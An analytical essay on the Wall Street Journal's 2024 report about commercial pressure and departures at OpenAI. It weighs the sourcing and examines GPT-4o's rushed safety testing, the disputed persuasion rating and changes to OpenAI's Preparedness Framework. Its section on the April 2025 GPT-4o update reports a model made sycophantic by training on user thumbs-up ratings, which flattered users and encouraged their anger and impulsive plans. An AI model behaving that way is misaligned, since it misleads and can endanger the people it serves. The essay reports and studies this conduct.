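# The Wall Street Journal's 2024 report on commercial pressure and departures at OpenAI

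## What did the article report, and on what evidence?

The Wall Street Journal published Deepa Seetharaman's news article *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* online on 27 September 2024, two days after OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and two senior research executives announced that they were leaving. More than 20 researchers and executives had left that year, and Seetharaman, who covered artificial intelligence for the paper, linked the departures to OpenAI's change from a research laboratory into a company that sells products. Seetharaman also reported that OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, which it launched on 13 May 2024.

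OpenAI was founded in late 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory to build artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do anything the human brain can, for everyone's benefit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board kept control, and a cap limited what investors could earn. ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022, made it famous. A year later the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been candid with its members. Five days later Altman was back and several directors had resigned. Employees call the episode "the blip", according to the Fortune article *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024). A law firm hired by the new board found that trust between the old board and Altman had broken down, but that his conduct did not require his removal.

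### The company in September 2024

Seetharaman reported that OpenAI had more than doubled its staff in ten months, from 770 employees at the time of the blip to 1,700. Kahn and colleagues gave similar figures, with growth from fewer than 800 to nearly 1,800. The Star's *OpenAI, still haunted by its chaotic past, is trying to grow up* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report from earlier that month, gives a count of more than 1,700 and adds that 80% of them had started after ChatGPT came out. That leaves perhaps 340 people who had worked at OpenAI when it was mainly a laboratory. The twenty-odd departures are a small number for a company of 1,700 but a larger share of that early group, though some of the people who left may have been recent hires.

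The newcomers also differed from earlier employees. Kahn and colleagues wrote that many came from large technology companies or ordinary fast-growing startups, and worked in product management, sales, risk or relations with outside developers. One of their sources had noticed fewer "conversations about research, more conversations about product or deployment into society."

Seetharaman wrote that OpenAI had hired its first finance and product chiefs, but the finance chief was not the first. OpenAI (2024) announced on 10 June that Sarah Friar, formerly chief executive of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, would be chief financial officer and that Kevin Weil, who had run product at Instagram and Twitter, would be chief product officer. The announcement does not describe Friar as the first. TIME reported at the time that the finance post had been empty for two years, and Fortune (2026) names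 Brad Lightcap as its previous holder, from 2018 to 2022. The error does little to weaken the argument, since a company that goes two years without a finance chief and then hires one from a listed company is plainly changing. But a reader might judge the care taken over the rest of the article by checkable details like this one.

The financial figures are better supported. Seetharaman gave annualized revenue of about $4 billion (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) and losses of billions of dollars a year. *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales* (Ma, 2024) reports figures that The New York Times took from documents shown to potential investors. August revenue was $300 million, or $3.6 billion annualized, and was growing fast. OpenAI expected 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion and a loss of $5 billion, excluding the cost of paying staff in shares. Its largest expense was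 computing power rented from Microsoft, its main investor.

Later accounts support this. Tolomia (2026) reported for Quartz that leaked audited documents show the same 2024 revenue, $3.7 billion. Asianet Newsable, citing the Financial Times, gives a net loss of $5 billion for the year. In a later post quoted by Sherwood News, Friar put annualized revenue for 2024 at $6 billion, which is consistent with the lower figure if, as seems likely, she was counting from the last months of the year. On the full-year figures, OpenAI spent about $2.35 for each dollar of revenue and needed investors to cover the difference.

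### The argument

Seetharaman began with the conflict between the mission OpenAI had set when it was a nonprofit and its new need to ship products and satisfy investors. Some long-serving scientists told Seetharaman that the inflow of cash and the prospect of huge profits had corrupted the company's culture. Other staff thought commercial growth was necessary because models cost billions of dollars to develop and run, and because AI would change people's lives only once it left the laboratory.

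The only notable outside source on this point was Tim Shi, an early OpenAI employee who had since become chief technology officer of Cresta, a startup that sells AI for call centres. Shi said that a product culture differs greatly from a research culture and that it is hard to maintain both at once. His account is milder than the headline, since it doesn't require anyone to have behaved badly. In his account, the two kinds of work attract different people, who want different things from the same employer.

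Three weeks earlier, The Star's reprint, based on interviews with more than 20 current and former employees and board members, had raised the same question of whether OpenAI was a laboratory for humanity's benefit or an aspiring industrial giant. It also traced the conflict through earlier splits, including the departure of the researchers who founded the rival company Anthropic because they feared that commercial forces were pushing OpenAI's technology to market before proper safeguards existed. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave management's view on the record in that article, saying that scaling a company means constant trade-offs and that some people might not like them.

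Seetharaman mostly added details, many about relations among the executives, which the article compared to a soap opera. After the blip, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, tried to win back Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to fire Altman. They brought him cards and letters from colleagues. Sutskever seemed ready to return, but then Brockman called to say the offer had been withdrawn. Brockman also caused friction. According to Seetharaman, Altman met with him and told him to take time off, and in August Brockman went on leave for the rest of the year.

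The article then turned to product launches, with GPT-4o as its main example. Safety staff had nine days to test the model and worked 20-hour days to finish, because Altman wanted it out before Google's developer conference. Seetharaman reported that further analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion, its ability to change people's beliefs or actions. Murati had held back other products that seemed unready. Some employees believed that OpenAI had lost its lead over competitors.

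Finally, the article reported that current and former employees described Altman as "largely detached from the day-to-day" while he travelled the world to promote AI and raise money for chips and data centres. OpenAI disputed this. Kahn and colleagues offer some support for the claim as it relates to how Altman spent his time. They wrote that he had concentrated on public speaking, officials, partnerships and fundraising, and had left technical development to other executives. When Murati resigned, Altman told staff in a memo that he would personally oversee the technical side for the time being. But chief executives commonly delegate research to a chief technology officer. Whether that amounts to detachment depends on what one thinks the job requires, which an engineer waiting for a decision may see differently from an investor.

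### Sources and replies

Most of Seetharaman's sources were current and former employees and people close to the company, and most were unnamed. They had good reason to want anonymity, because people who left OpenAI had been asked to sign papers under which they could lose their shares, in some cases worth millions of dollars, if they criticized the company. OpenAI revoked the practice in 2024, but according to The Star, its discovery left staff with new worries, and researcher Todor Markov resigned over it in June, writing to colleagues that the leadership had repeatedly misled them. The former executives quoted in The Star and the people who spoke to Kahn and colleagues asked for anonymity because they had signed nondisclosure agreements.

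So anonymity is weak evidence that a source had something to hide, but it does make the reporting harder to assess. Nobody outside the Journal can tell whether a given statement came from a witness or from someone who heard about it secondhand, or whether "employees" means three people or thirty. The people who talk to a reporter are also not a fair sample, because unhappy people have more reason to talk. Kahn and colleagues did find current employees who were content with the changes and hoped for less conflict now that colleagues they considered too academic, or too worried about safety ever to release anything, were leaving. That is a less flattering version of the pro-growth view than the one in Seetharaman's article, and it suggests that the disagreement inside OpenAI was real, with people on both sides.

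OpenAI declined to answer most of the specific points that Seetharaman put to it, but it rejected the general characterization of the company and disputed the claim about Altman. Its refusal to answer the other points does not confirm them, but it leaves readers with no competing account. Four days later, a spokesperson told Kahn and colleagues that OpenAI disagreed with "many of the characterizations" in their article, while conceding that the change from an unknown laboratory to a global company "requires growth and adaptation." By then OpenAI was more forthcoming about GPT-4o, and defended both its process and its rating of the model.

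The Journal disclosed its own business tie to OpenAI, which had licensed journalism from the Journal's owner, News Corp, in May 2024. According to OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024), the agreement lets OpenAI show material from the Journal and other News Corp titles in answer to users' questions, and gives it access to their archives. It is difficult to see any influence from the deal in Seetharaman's article, which was not gentle on OpenAI, though such a deal might tempt a newspaper to go easy on its owner's partner.

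How far to trust reporting based on unnamed insiders depends on the claim. Insiders are good witnesses to events that several of them saw, such as how many days a team had for its tests, whether a launch date moved, or whether two executives turned up at a colleague's door with a bundle of letters. Such events leave traces in calendars and messages, a reporter can check one account against another, and a company can usually disprove a false story. Kahn and colleagues wrote that they had independently confirmed aspects of the GPT-4o timeline from multiple sources. This adds considerable support, although two newsrooms drawing on the same few hundred people may well have talked to some of the same ones. Fortune also attributes the nine-day figure to a single source.

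Motives are harder to establish than events, because a colleague can report what Altman ordered or what reason he gave but can only guess at the rest. In the case of Brockman's leave, either man could confirm or deny that Altman met Brockman and suggested time off, but whether Brockman was pushed is a matter of interpretation. One of Fortune's sources said Brockman had been "voluntold", while OpenAI said the decision was entirely his own, and both descriptions could fit the same conversation. Murati's resignation raises the same difficulty, since Kahn and colleagues thought months of pressure had taken a toll and Murati's spokesperson flatly denied it.

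The article's headline thesis was that becoming a business was tearing OpenAI apart. Seetharaman could show that people left, that the company had changed, and that some current and former employees connected the two. The evidence that the change caused the departures is weaker, because it rests on those employees' judgement. The sourcing also shows that some experienced scientists believed money had corrupted the culture, but it cannot establish much more.

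### Print version and reception

A shorter version ran on the Journal's front page on Saturday 28 September under the headline "Exits at OpenAI Lay Bare Internal Tensions". That headline is more cautious than the online one, since a company can have internal tensions without falling apart, but the cuts made the article itself less cautious. The print version omits Shi's remark, which came from a named speaker and gave the most forgiving explanation of the trouble. It also omits the growth in headcount, which readers need to compare the number of departures with the size of the staff, and Altman's public denial, in Turin, that the departures were related to the restructuring plan. The online text is therefore the better basis for weighing the argument.

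Other outlets covered the article immediately, sometimes without its qualifications. A post on the technology forum Slashdot, *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*, used the Journal's headline and reduced the article to departures, rushed launches, inadequate testing and an absent chief executive. The technology site Beebom went further the next month. It reported that, according to current and former staff, OpenAI was no longer a research organization, left out the employees who thought commercial growth was necessary, and itself concluded that the company had strayed from its mission.

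The newsletter Transformer was more careful about why Murati and the two research executives had left, writing "We don't really know". Its digest of the week cited both Seetharaman's account and a report in The Information, a technology publication, that blamed burnout and "turf wars" among executives and described Altman as avoiding hard decisions and leaving them to Murati. The digest also included Altman's denial about the restructuring.

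## Was GPT-4o's safety testing cut short, and did the model exceed OpenAI's limit?

The claim about GPT-4o is easier to check than most of the article because, less than five months before the launch, OpenAI had published which test results would stop it from releasing a model. GPT-4o was its first big chance to apply this procedure.

### The release rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. OpenAI committed to testing its models in four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy, meaning a model's capacity to acquire resources, copy itself or improve itself with little human help. In each category, a model would get a score of low, medium, high or critical, both with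 and without safeguards. These safeguards, which OpenAI calls "mitigations", include training a model to refuse certain requests and limiting who may use it. OpenAI could deploy only models that scored medium or below after mitigation.

For persuasion, the score depended on what kind of human effort a model could replace at almost no cost. A model scored medium if it was about as persuasive as ordinary human writing or talk, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. It scored high if it matched a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. The gap between these levels is very large, and OpenAI gave no example of such an agent and no unit for measuring one. It admitted that all its thresholds were speculative. Anyone turning survey results into a score therefore had to use a good deal of judgement.

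Several groups had a role in that judgement. The Preparedness team ran the tests, and the Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from across the company, weighed the results and recommended a rating. The chief executive or someone he designated made the decision, and the board could reverse it. The leadership could also decide without the advisory group.

### One week or nine days

The Washington Post was the first to report on the testing, in a July 2024 article, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Three unnamed people told the Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through the new tests to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI invited staff to a party to celebrate the product before the tests began. Testers then squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, and one of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

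Planning the party in advance proves less than it seems to, because companies book rooms ahead and the employees themselves expected the model to pass. It does suggest that nobody in charge thought failure likely enough to wait for the test results before planning a celebration.

The Post also spoke to a representative of the Preparedness team, who defended the work. He confirmed that the evaluations took one week and said this was enough time, though the timing had been "squeezed". In April he and the company's leaders, including Murati, had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Although other employees thought OpenAI had treated the testing as an afterthought, his team held dry runs and put human evaluators in several cities on standby, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also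 warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. Yet he also said that the team was rethinking its whole approach, and that its conclusion afterwards had been "Let's not do it again." A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but recognized that the launch had been stressful, and that it would allow more time in future.

*The Reason So Many Senior Executives Are Leaving OpenAI*, a blog's repost of Seetharaman's Journal article, adds that researchers worked long hours for nine days because OpenAI had asked them for more comprehensive testing than it first planned. They had no time to double-check their work, and the initial finding that GPT-4o was safe enough to deploy was based on incomplete data.

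Kahn and colleagues then reported, citing one source, that safety teams had pleaded with Murati for more time. She had sometimes granted such requests, over the objections of the commercial teams, but this time she said the date could not move. Google's conference opened on 14 May, the day after the launch, and OpenAI knew that Google planned to tease a model with similar abilities there.

All three accounts describe a fixed date and a safety team short of time. None says that OpenAI released GPT-4o untested or overrode a failing result. The week and the nine days may be the same period, since a working week plus the weekends on either side is nine days. Or the Post's sources may have counted only the Preparedness evaluations, while the others counted all the safety work.

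The accounts conflict more seriously on whether the team finished. The Preparedness representative said a week was enough to complete the tests, while Kahn and colleagues reported that testing was "not entirely concluded or verified" at launch. Both could be true if the team ran every test but did not check every result, which is close to what Seetharaman described. OpenAI also told Kahn and colleagues that only its internal safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model. That is hard to reconcile with its representative's account in July, in which the team knew weeks ahead that time would be tight and planned around the launch date instead of moving it.

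The fallback plan makes Murati's refusal look more reasonable than it does in Fortune's account alone, because OpenAI could still change which version of the model it launched on the fixed date. The plan could only help, though, if a warning arrived before 13 May. Testing also extended beyond the nine days. OpenAI later wrote that it had evaluated GPT-4o throughout its development and made "a final sweep" before launch, and it presumably compressed this last round.

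So the testing was rushed. The best evidence is that OpenAI's own representative admitted it, though they had good reason to deny it. Whether the rush did any harm depends on what the team found afterwards.

### The disputed persuasion result

Seetharaman reported that when the analysis after the launch put GPT-4o above OpenAI's limit for persuasion, the team alerted senior executives and worked on a fix. Some employees complained that with more time they could have dealt with the problem before the model reached users. Kahn and colleagues, relying on a single source, reported more cautiously that a safety researcher found that the model "seemed" to exceed the threshold and told colleagues it might deserve a high rating.

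OpenAI told both publications that a flaw in the method had inflated the later results and that the medium rating stood. OpenAI thus conceded that the tests had produced a higher reading, but disputed its validity. Neither article describes the flaw. OpenAI also told Kahn and colleagues that hundreds of millions of people had used the model safely. That is a poor answer to a worry about persuasion, because people whose opinions shift a little after talking to a chatbot do not usually report it, as they might a crash or a data leak.

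OpenAI had published its own results in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, nearly three months after the launch. The Safety Advisory Group had recommended rating the model borderline medium for persuasion and low in every other category. A model's overall rating is its highest score in any category, so persuasion alone made GPT-4o a medium-risk model.

The rating came from a study of text. OpenAI measured how much GPT-4o's articles and conversations with it changed people's opinions on selected political topics, and compared the effect with that of articles by professional writers. The AI material was no more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons. This put the model "marginally" into the medium category, under thresholds fixed before the study.

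To test voice, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in American states where the Senate race was not close, and asked about hypothetical party preferences. Audio clips made by GPT-4o had 78% of the effect of clips made by humans, and spoken conversations with it had 65% of the effect of conversations with another person. A week later OpenAI measured an effect of 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the AI clips, so almost none of the effect lasted. OpenAI rated the risk from voice as low.

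The voice study is larger and more carefully described than the text study, but it has little bearing on whether OpenAI tested enough before 13 May, because the model released that day could produce only text. OpenAI held back the voice features for further safety work, and when it published the card it was offering the new voice mode only in a limited trial. The work of the more than 100 outside testers credited in the card is also limited evidence of testing before the launch. It ran from early March until late June, so some of it came after the launch, and much of it concerned speech. Two outside laboratories, METR and Apollo Research, also examined the model after the May release, but they tested for autonomy and scheming (working around human oversight to reach a goal), not for persuasion.

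When OpenAI discusses persuasion in the card, it doesn't mention a higher reading, a flawed method or a fix. Elsewhere in the card, it says the text model "did not score higher than Medium risk". Neither Seetharaman nor Kahn and colleagues gave a date for the disputed analysis. If it came before August, that statement is true only because OpenAI had already discarded the analysis, and readers of the card had no way to know this. If it came later, OpenAI could not have included it in the card.

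The published results support OpenAI's rating. GPT-4o failed to beat a professional's article in nine of twelve comparisons, which is a long way from being able to sway a country. OpenAI later gave its stronger model o1 a medium score because it wrote about as persuasively as people do but did not outperform the best human writers, and OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* also records a medium score. It would be odd if GPT-4o had posed a greater persuasion risk than the models that followed it. But OpenAI produced all these ratings itself, and the persuasion section of GPT-4o's card covers only political opinion. Under the 2023 framework, persuasion also included deception and social engineering, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password. A high score could have come from a test of those skills, which the political studies did not measure.

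### What the rule required

If the later reading was right, whether OpenAI broke its rule depends on which version of the model the researcher had tested. A high score for GPT-4o without its safeguards would not by itself have barred the release, as long as the safeguards brought the score down to medium. But if the score was high even with the safeguards in place, OpenAI should not have released the model in May. In that case, it would have broken its rule unknowingly, because its staff had judged the model safe on the results they had before they finished checking.

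OpenAI had no explicit rule for recalling a model already in public use. Its closest commitment was a promise that it "will not continue with deployment" of a model that scores high on risk until mitigations bring the score down to medium. "Continue" ordinarily covers a model that people are already using, and OpenAI defined deployment broadly, to include all the ways of releasing a technology. On that reading, it had to withdraw GPT-4o, restrict it to trusted users or repair it before public use could continue. But the promise may have been meant only for models that had not yet been released. OpenAI's worked example of a high persuasion score concerns a newly trained model, and the company adds safeguards, tests again and brings in an outside auditor before releasing it.

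The framework also had a fast track that let the Preparedness team ask the Safety Advisory Group for an urgent review when its understanding of a model's safety changed. None of the three news accounts reports whether anyone used it.

If the reading was wrong, the medium score was correct and the release complied with the rule. OpenAI would still have been right partly by luck, because it relied on results that its staff had not had time to verify. The episode would also show that a flaw in one of its persuasion tests could raise a model's risk score by a whole level. An error of the same size in the other direction would let a dangerous model through, and nobody would have a reason to look for it.

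The public evidence shows that OpenAI released GPT-4o on preliminary results, and that some of its staff later obtained a result which, if correct, could have barred the release. The journalist Garrison Lovely goes beyond this evidence in claiming that OpenAI released a model that it then found too risky to release. His claim holds only if the later result was correct, applied to the model with its safeguards on, and was OpenAI's finding and not just that of some of its staff. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because under the framework a researcher's result became a rating only when the leadership accepted it, and the leadership stood by medium. This does little to vindicate OpenAI, though, since the leaders who rejected the result would have had to pull the company's main product if they had accepted it.

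OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing the later analysis. Readers would need its date, the tests used, whether the model had its safeguards on, the scores before and after the correction, and an account of the flaw detailed enough for another researcher to check. The Safety Advisory Group's record, if there is one, would show who rejected the result and when. The 2023 framework provided for most of this internally. OpenAI promised to document reports and decisions, and to have independent auditors reproduce its findings or review its methods, though at intervals of its own choosing. Unless OpenAI publishes this information, the public has to take the company's word. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, made the general point to the Post in July: "We have no meaningful assurances that internal policies are being faithfully followed".

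### Persuasion leaves the framework

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the rules under which the dispute arose. Its new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, and persuasion is not one of them, so the disputed persuasion score could not have held up GPT-4o under these rules. According to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, OpenAI would also now consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

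OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will instead handle persuasion through limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. A likely reason for the change is the framework's new test for which dangers to include. As The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains, a danger must now be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

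An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who asked Goldman and Kahn not to name him, thought the change was reasonable. He said persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly harmful than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. Researchers at Cornell and MIT have found that conversations with chatbots can lead people to question conspiracy theories, so it would be strange to treat persuasion only as a danger.

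Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake because language models were becoming so persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said it ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI policy as thezvi, wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that he had considered the inclusion of persuasion one of the best things about the original framework, because comparable documents from other laboratories left it out. He objected that OpenAI had not even included it on the new list of risks that need more research.

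That last objection seems the strongest. If persuasion is hard to measure, as the GPT-4o dispute suggests, the natural response is to work on better tests, which OpenAI said was the purpose of the research list. Monitoring and terms of service can catch a campaign that misuses a model, but only after its release.

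## Did commercial deadlines override safety review at other launches?

Seetharaman presented the rush to release GPT-4o as part of a pattern of hurried launches, but also reported that Murati had repeatedly delayed search and voice products because she thought they weren't ready. Search would have put OpenAI in direct competition with Google, so delaying it probably had a commercial cost.

Safety was at least part of the reason in the case of voice. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the new voice sighed, paused for breath and became so flirtatious during a livestreamed demonstration that OpenAI cut the sound. Outside testers told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when they finished their work.

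The testers' reaction had raised a question about attachment that the delay did not settle. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied it only that autumn, when some customers already had the feature. They analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month. Voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, but the result gave OpenAI some reason not to treat heavy use as a sign that a product was good for people.

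OpenAI could hold back a launch, but it seems to have relied heavily on Murati to do so, and her authority had limits. She told the safety teams that GPT-4o's launch date could not change, and four months later her own teams lost an argument about the next big model.

### o1, September 2024

OpenAI unveiled o1, a model built for tasks that need reasoning, logic and mathematics, on 12 September 2024, two weeks before the Journal article. Kahn and colleagues reported that Altman pushed to release it almost as soon as its training ended, because he was eager to show potential investors that OpenAI was still ahead. The company was trying to raise as much as $7 billion at a valuation of $150 billion. Many teams under Murati thought o1 was not ready and that nobody had really shaped it into a product. Some staff found it too inconsistent and not safe enough to release. The leadership overruled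 them. The post-training team, which fine-tunes a model to make its answers more helpful and safer, normally finishes before a release, but it was still refining o1 weeks after the launch.

OpenAI replied through two members of its board's safety committee, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency. They said that the release "demonstrated rigorous evaluations and safety mitigations" and that OpenAI had delivered o1 safely. Both men have reputations to protect, which gives their statement some weight, but they were also defending a process they were responsible for overseeing. In the remarks that Kahn and colleagues quoted, they did not address whether staff objected or why Altman was in a hurry.

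Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI could have run all its safety tests on a model that its makers still considered unfinished. A chief executive may reasonably overrule a complaint that a product is inconsistent, especially when the company releases it as a "preview", as OpenAI did with o1. The complaint about safety is more serious, but it comes from one source, and Kahn and colleagues did not identify any test that OpenAI skipped or shortened. The same source gave the explanation about investors, which fits the timing of the funding round but is one insider's interpretation of Altman's motives.

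### Days instead of months

The evidence of shortened testing is stronger for the following spring. On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and other testers only days to evaluate its models. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and reported that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but by 2025 sometimes had less than a week. One current tester called this "reckless" and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

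When a reporter asked about the story the following week, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the Preparedness Framework, which the company had just updated. But having a written procedure does not adequately answer the complaint of people who say they had too little time to carry it out.

Eight sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and at least one of them seems to have been running the tests at the time. But the comparison with GPT-4 is less damning than it looks, because a developer that releases models more often will make smaller changes between them and may have less to test each time. Automated tests can also do in an afternoon what used to take people weeks. Neither point is much reassurance about dangers that nobody has thought to test for, since people tend to find those by spending a long time with a model.

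In July 2024, after the rushed safety testing of GPT-4o, OpenAI also said it would allow more time for testing in future. Nine months later, the Financial Times reported that testers again had about a week or less.

### The update that flattered users

The best-documented case came two weeks after that report, and much of the documentation comes from OpenAI itself. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, so that it flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

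OpenAI traced the fault to training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Developers adjust a model by scoring its answers and making high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people tend to press thumbs-up for answers that agree with them. Together with other changes, the added score weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

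In review, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these users were also more likely to come back daily, a measure that had become important to the product team. But some of the experts who try out each model by hand, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had liked it, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

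Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than it has acknowledged.

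Neither account mentions a deadline, and nobody seems to have cut the tests short. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and a model's personality was not formally grounds for blocking one. Commercial pressure affected an earlier decision, the choice of what to measure. A team that counts returning users will tend to prefer a model that flatters them, even if no executive orders a rushed launch.

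OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release in future, even when user data looked good. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, it replaced the update with a version from late March that was also too flattering, because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. That version stayed in use while the company worked on safer models. The two reporters found nearly 50 people who had had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Nobody knows how many of these crises flattery caused, and the withdrawn update was in use for only a few days.

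### The Deployment Safety Board

The 2026 trial of Musk v. Altman added sworn evidence about launches that preceded the article. In a recorded deposition, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had excused a new model from the Deployment Safety Board, the internal body that reviews risky releases before launch. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she said no. Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that she had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". She then made sure the model went through the board.

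Neither Peters nor Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, named the model, so readers could easily assume it was GPT-4o. It was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Before the board fired Altman in November 2023, Sutskever sent its independent directors a 52-page memo with a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, a lawyer questioning him about that section asks whether GPT-4 Turbo went through the DSB. The memo was written at least six months before GPT-4o launched.

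Sutskever's evidence does little to corroborate Murati's, because he got the story and the screenshots in that section from her. He had not asked Kwon about it, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board or whether Altman had wanted it to. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Murati has firsthand knowledge of what Altman said to her, but Kwon is better placed to say what the legal department had decided. When Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati and others to attack Altman's credibility, Altman answered in general terms. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him as saying: "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

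Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to the Californian news site Piedmont Exedra. Murati's testimony contradicts this if GPT-4 Turbo was the model she meant. By her account, the review took place, because she did not take Altman's word that it was unnecessary.

Tasha McCauley, a former director, also accused Altman of misrepresenting the legal advice about GPT-4 Turbo. Business Insider's account of her testimony, *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, reports that the model was due to launch in India. That detail may belong to a separate complaint raised at the trial, that OpenAI's partner Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 without first going through OpenAI's safety review. If so, the Microsoft test is the clearer example of a missed review, though OpenAI did not run it.

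An even earlier complaint concerned the release of ChatGPT. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about its release "without any semblance of board communication". Her testimony concerns what the directors knew and does not show that anyone skipped a test. Zilis is also hardly neutral, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

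Several witnesses at the trial disputed the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments, according to Miller (2026), who covered the case for the legal news service MLex. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher called by Musk's side, said his company xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI did. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict does not settle who was right about any of these launches.

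In September 2024, the evidence for a pattern therefore consisted of the GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and o1 launches, along with the earlier complaints about Microsoft and ChatGPT. Only GPT-4o had both a fixed commercial date and an admission from OpenAI that testing was squeezed. The 2025 episodes came after the article, but they make its general account more believable.

### Too hasty, and losing its lead?

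Some employees believed in 2024 that OpenAI had lost its lead over competitors. This is compatible with the complaint that it released models too early, since a company may rush because it is afraid of falling behind. OpenAI chose GPT-4o's launch date to get in ahead of Google, and Altman reportedly hurried o1's release to convince investors that the company was still in front.

Frequent launches may also slow a company down, because they take staff and computing power away from its next large model. The people still refining o1 after its release could not spend that time on its successor. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI cofounder, wrote after Murati's resignation that he and Barret Zoph, who led post-training, had "a fierce conflict about compute for what later became o1". Kahn and colleagues, who quoted the remark, noted that he did not elaborate. The remark shows that computing power was scarce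 enough for senior people to fight over, but the competing use could have been another research project rather than a product.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. The gap is consistent with product launches draining resources, but also with very large models being hard to build. o1 was a research advance as well as a product, so the effort spent on it was hardly wasted. Products also help pay for computing power.

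The belief that OpenAI had lost its lead was debatable in September 2024, when it had just released o1. It looks more justified now, at least commercially. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

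OpenAI then missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and several monthly sales targets in 2026, as Anthropic gained business customers and programmers. The Journal reported these misses, and Bloomberg summarized its report in *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI called the Journal's report "prime clickbait" and said it was "firing on all cylinders". However, The Next Web, which quoted the reply, wrote that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue.

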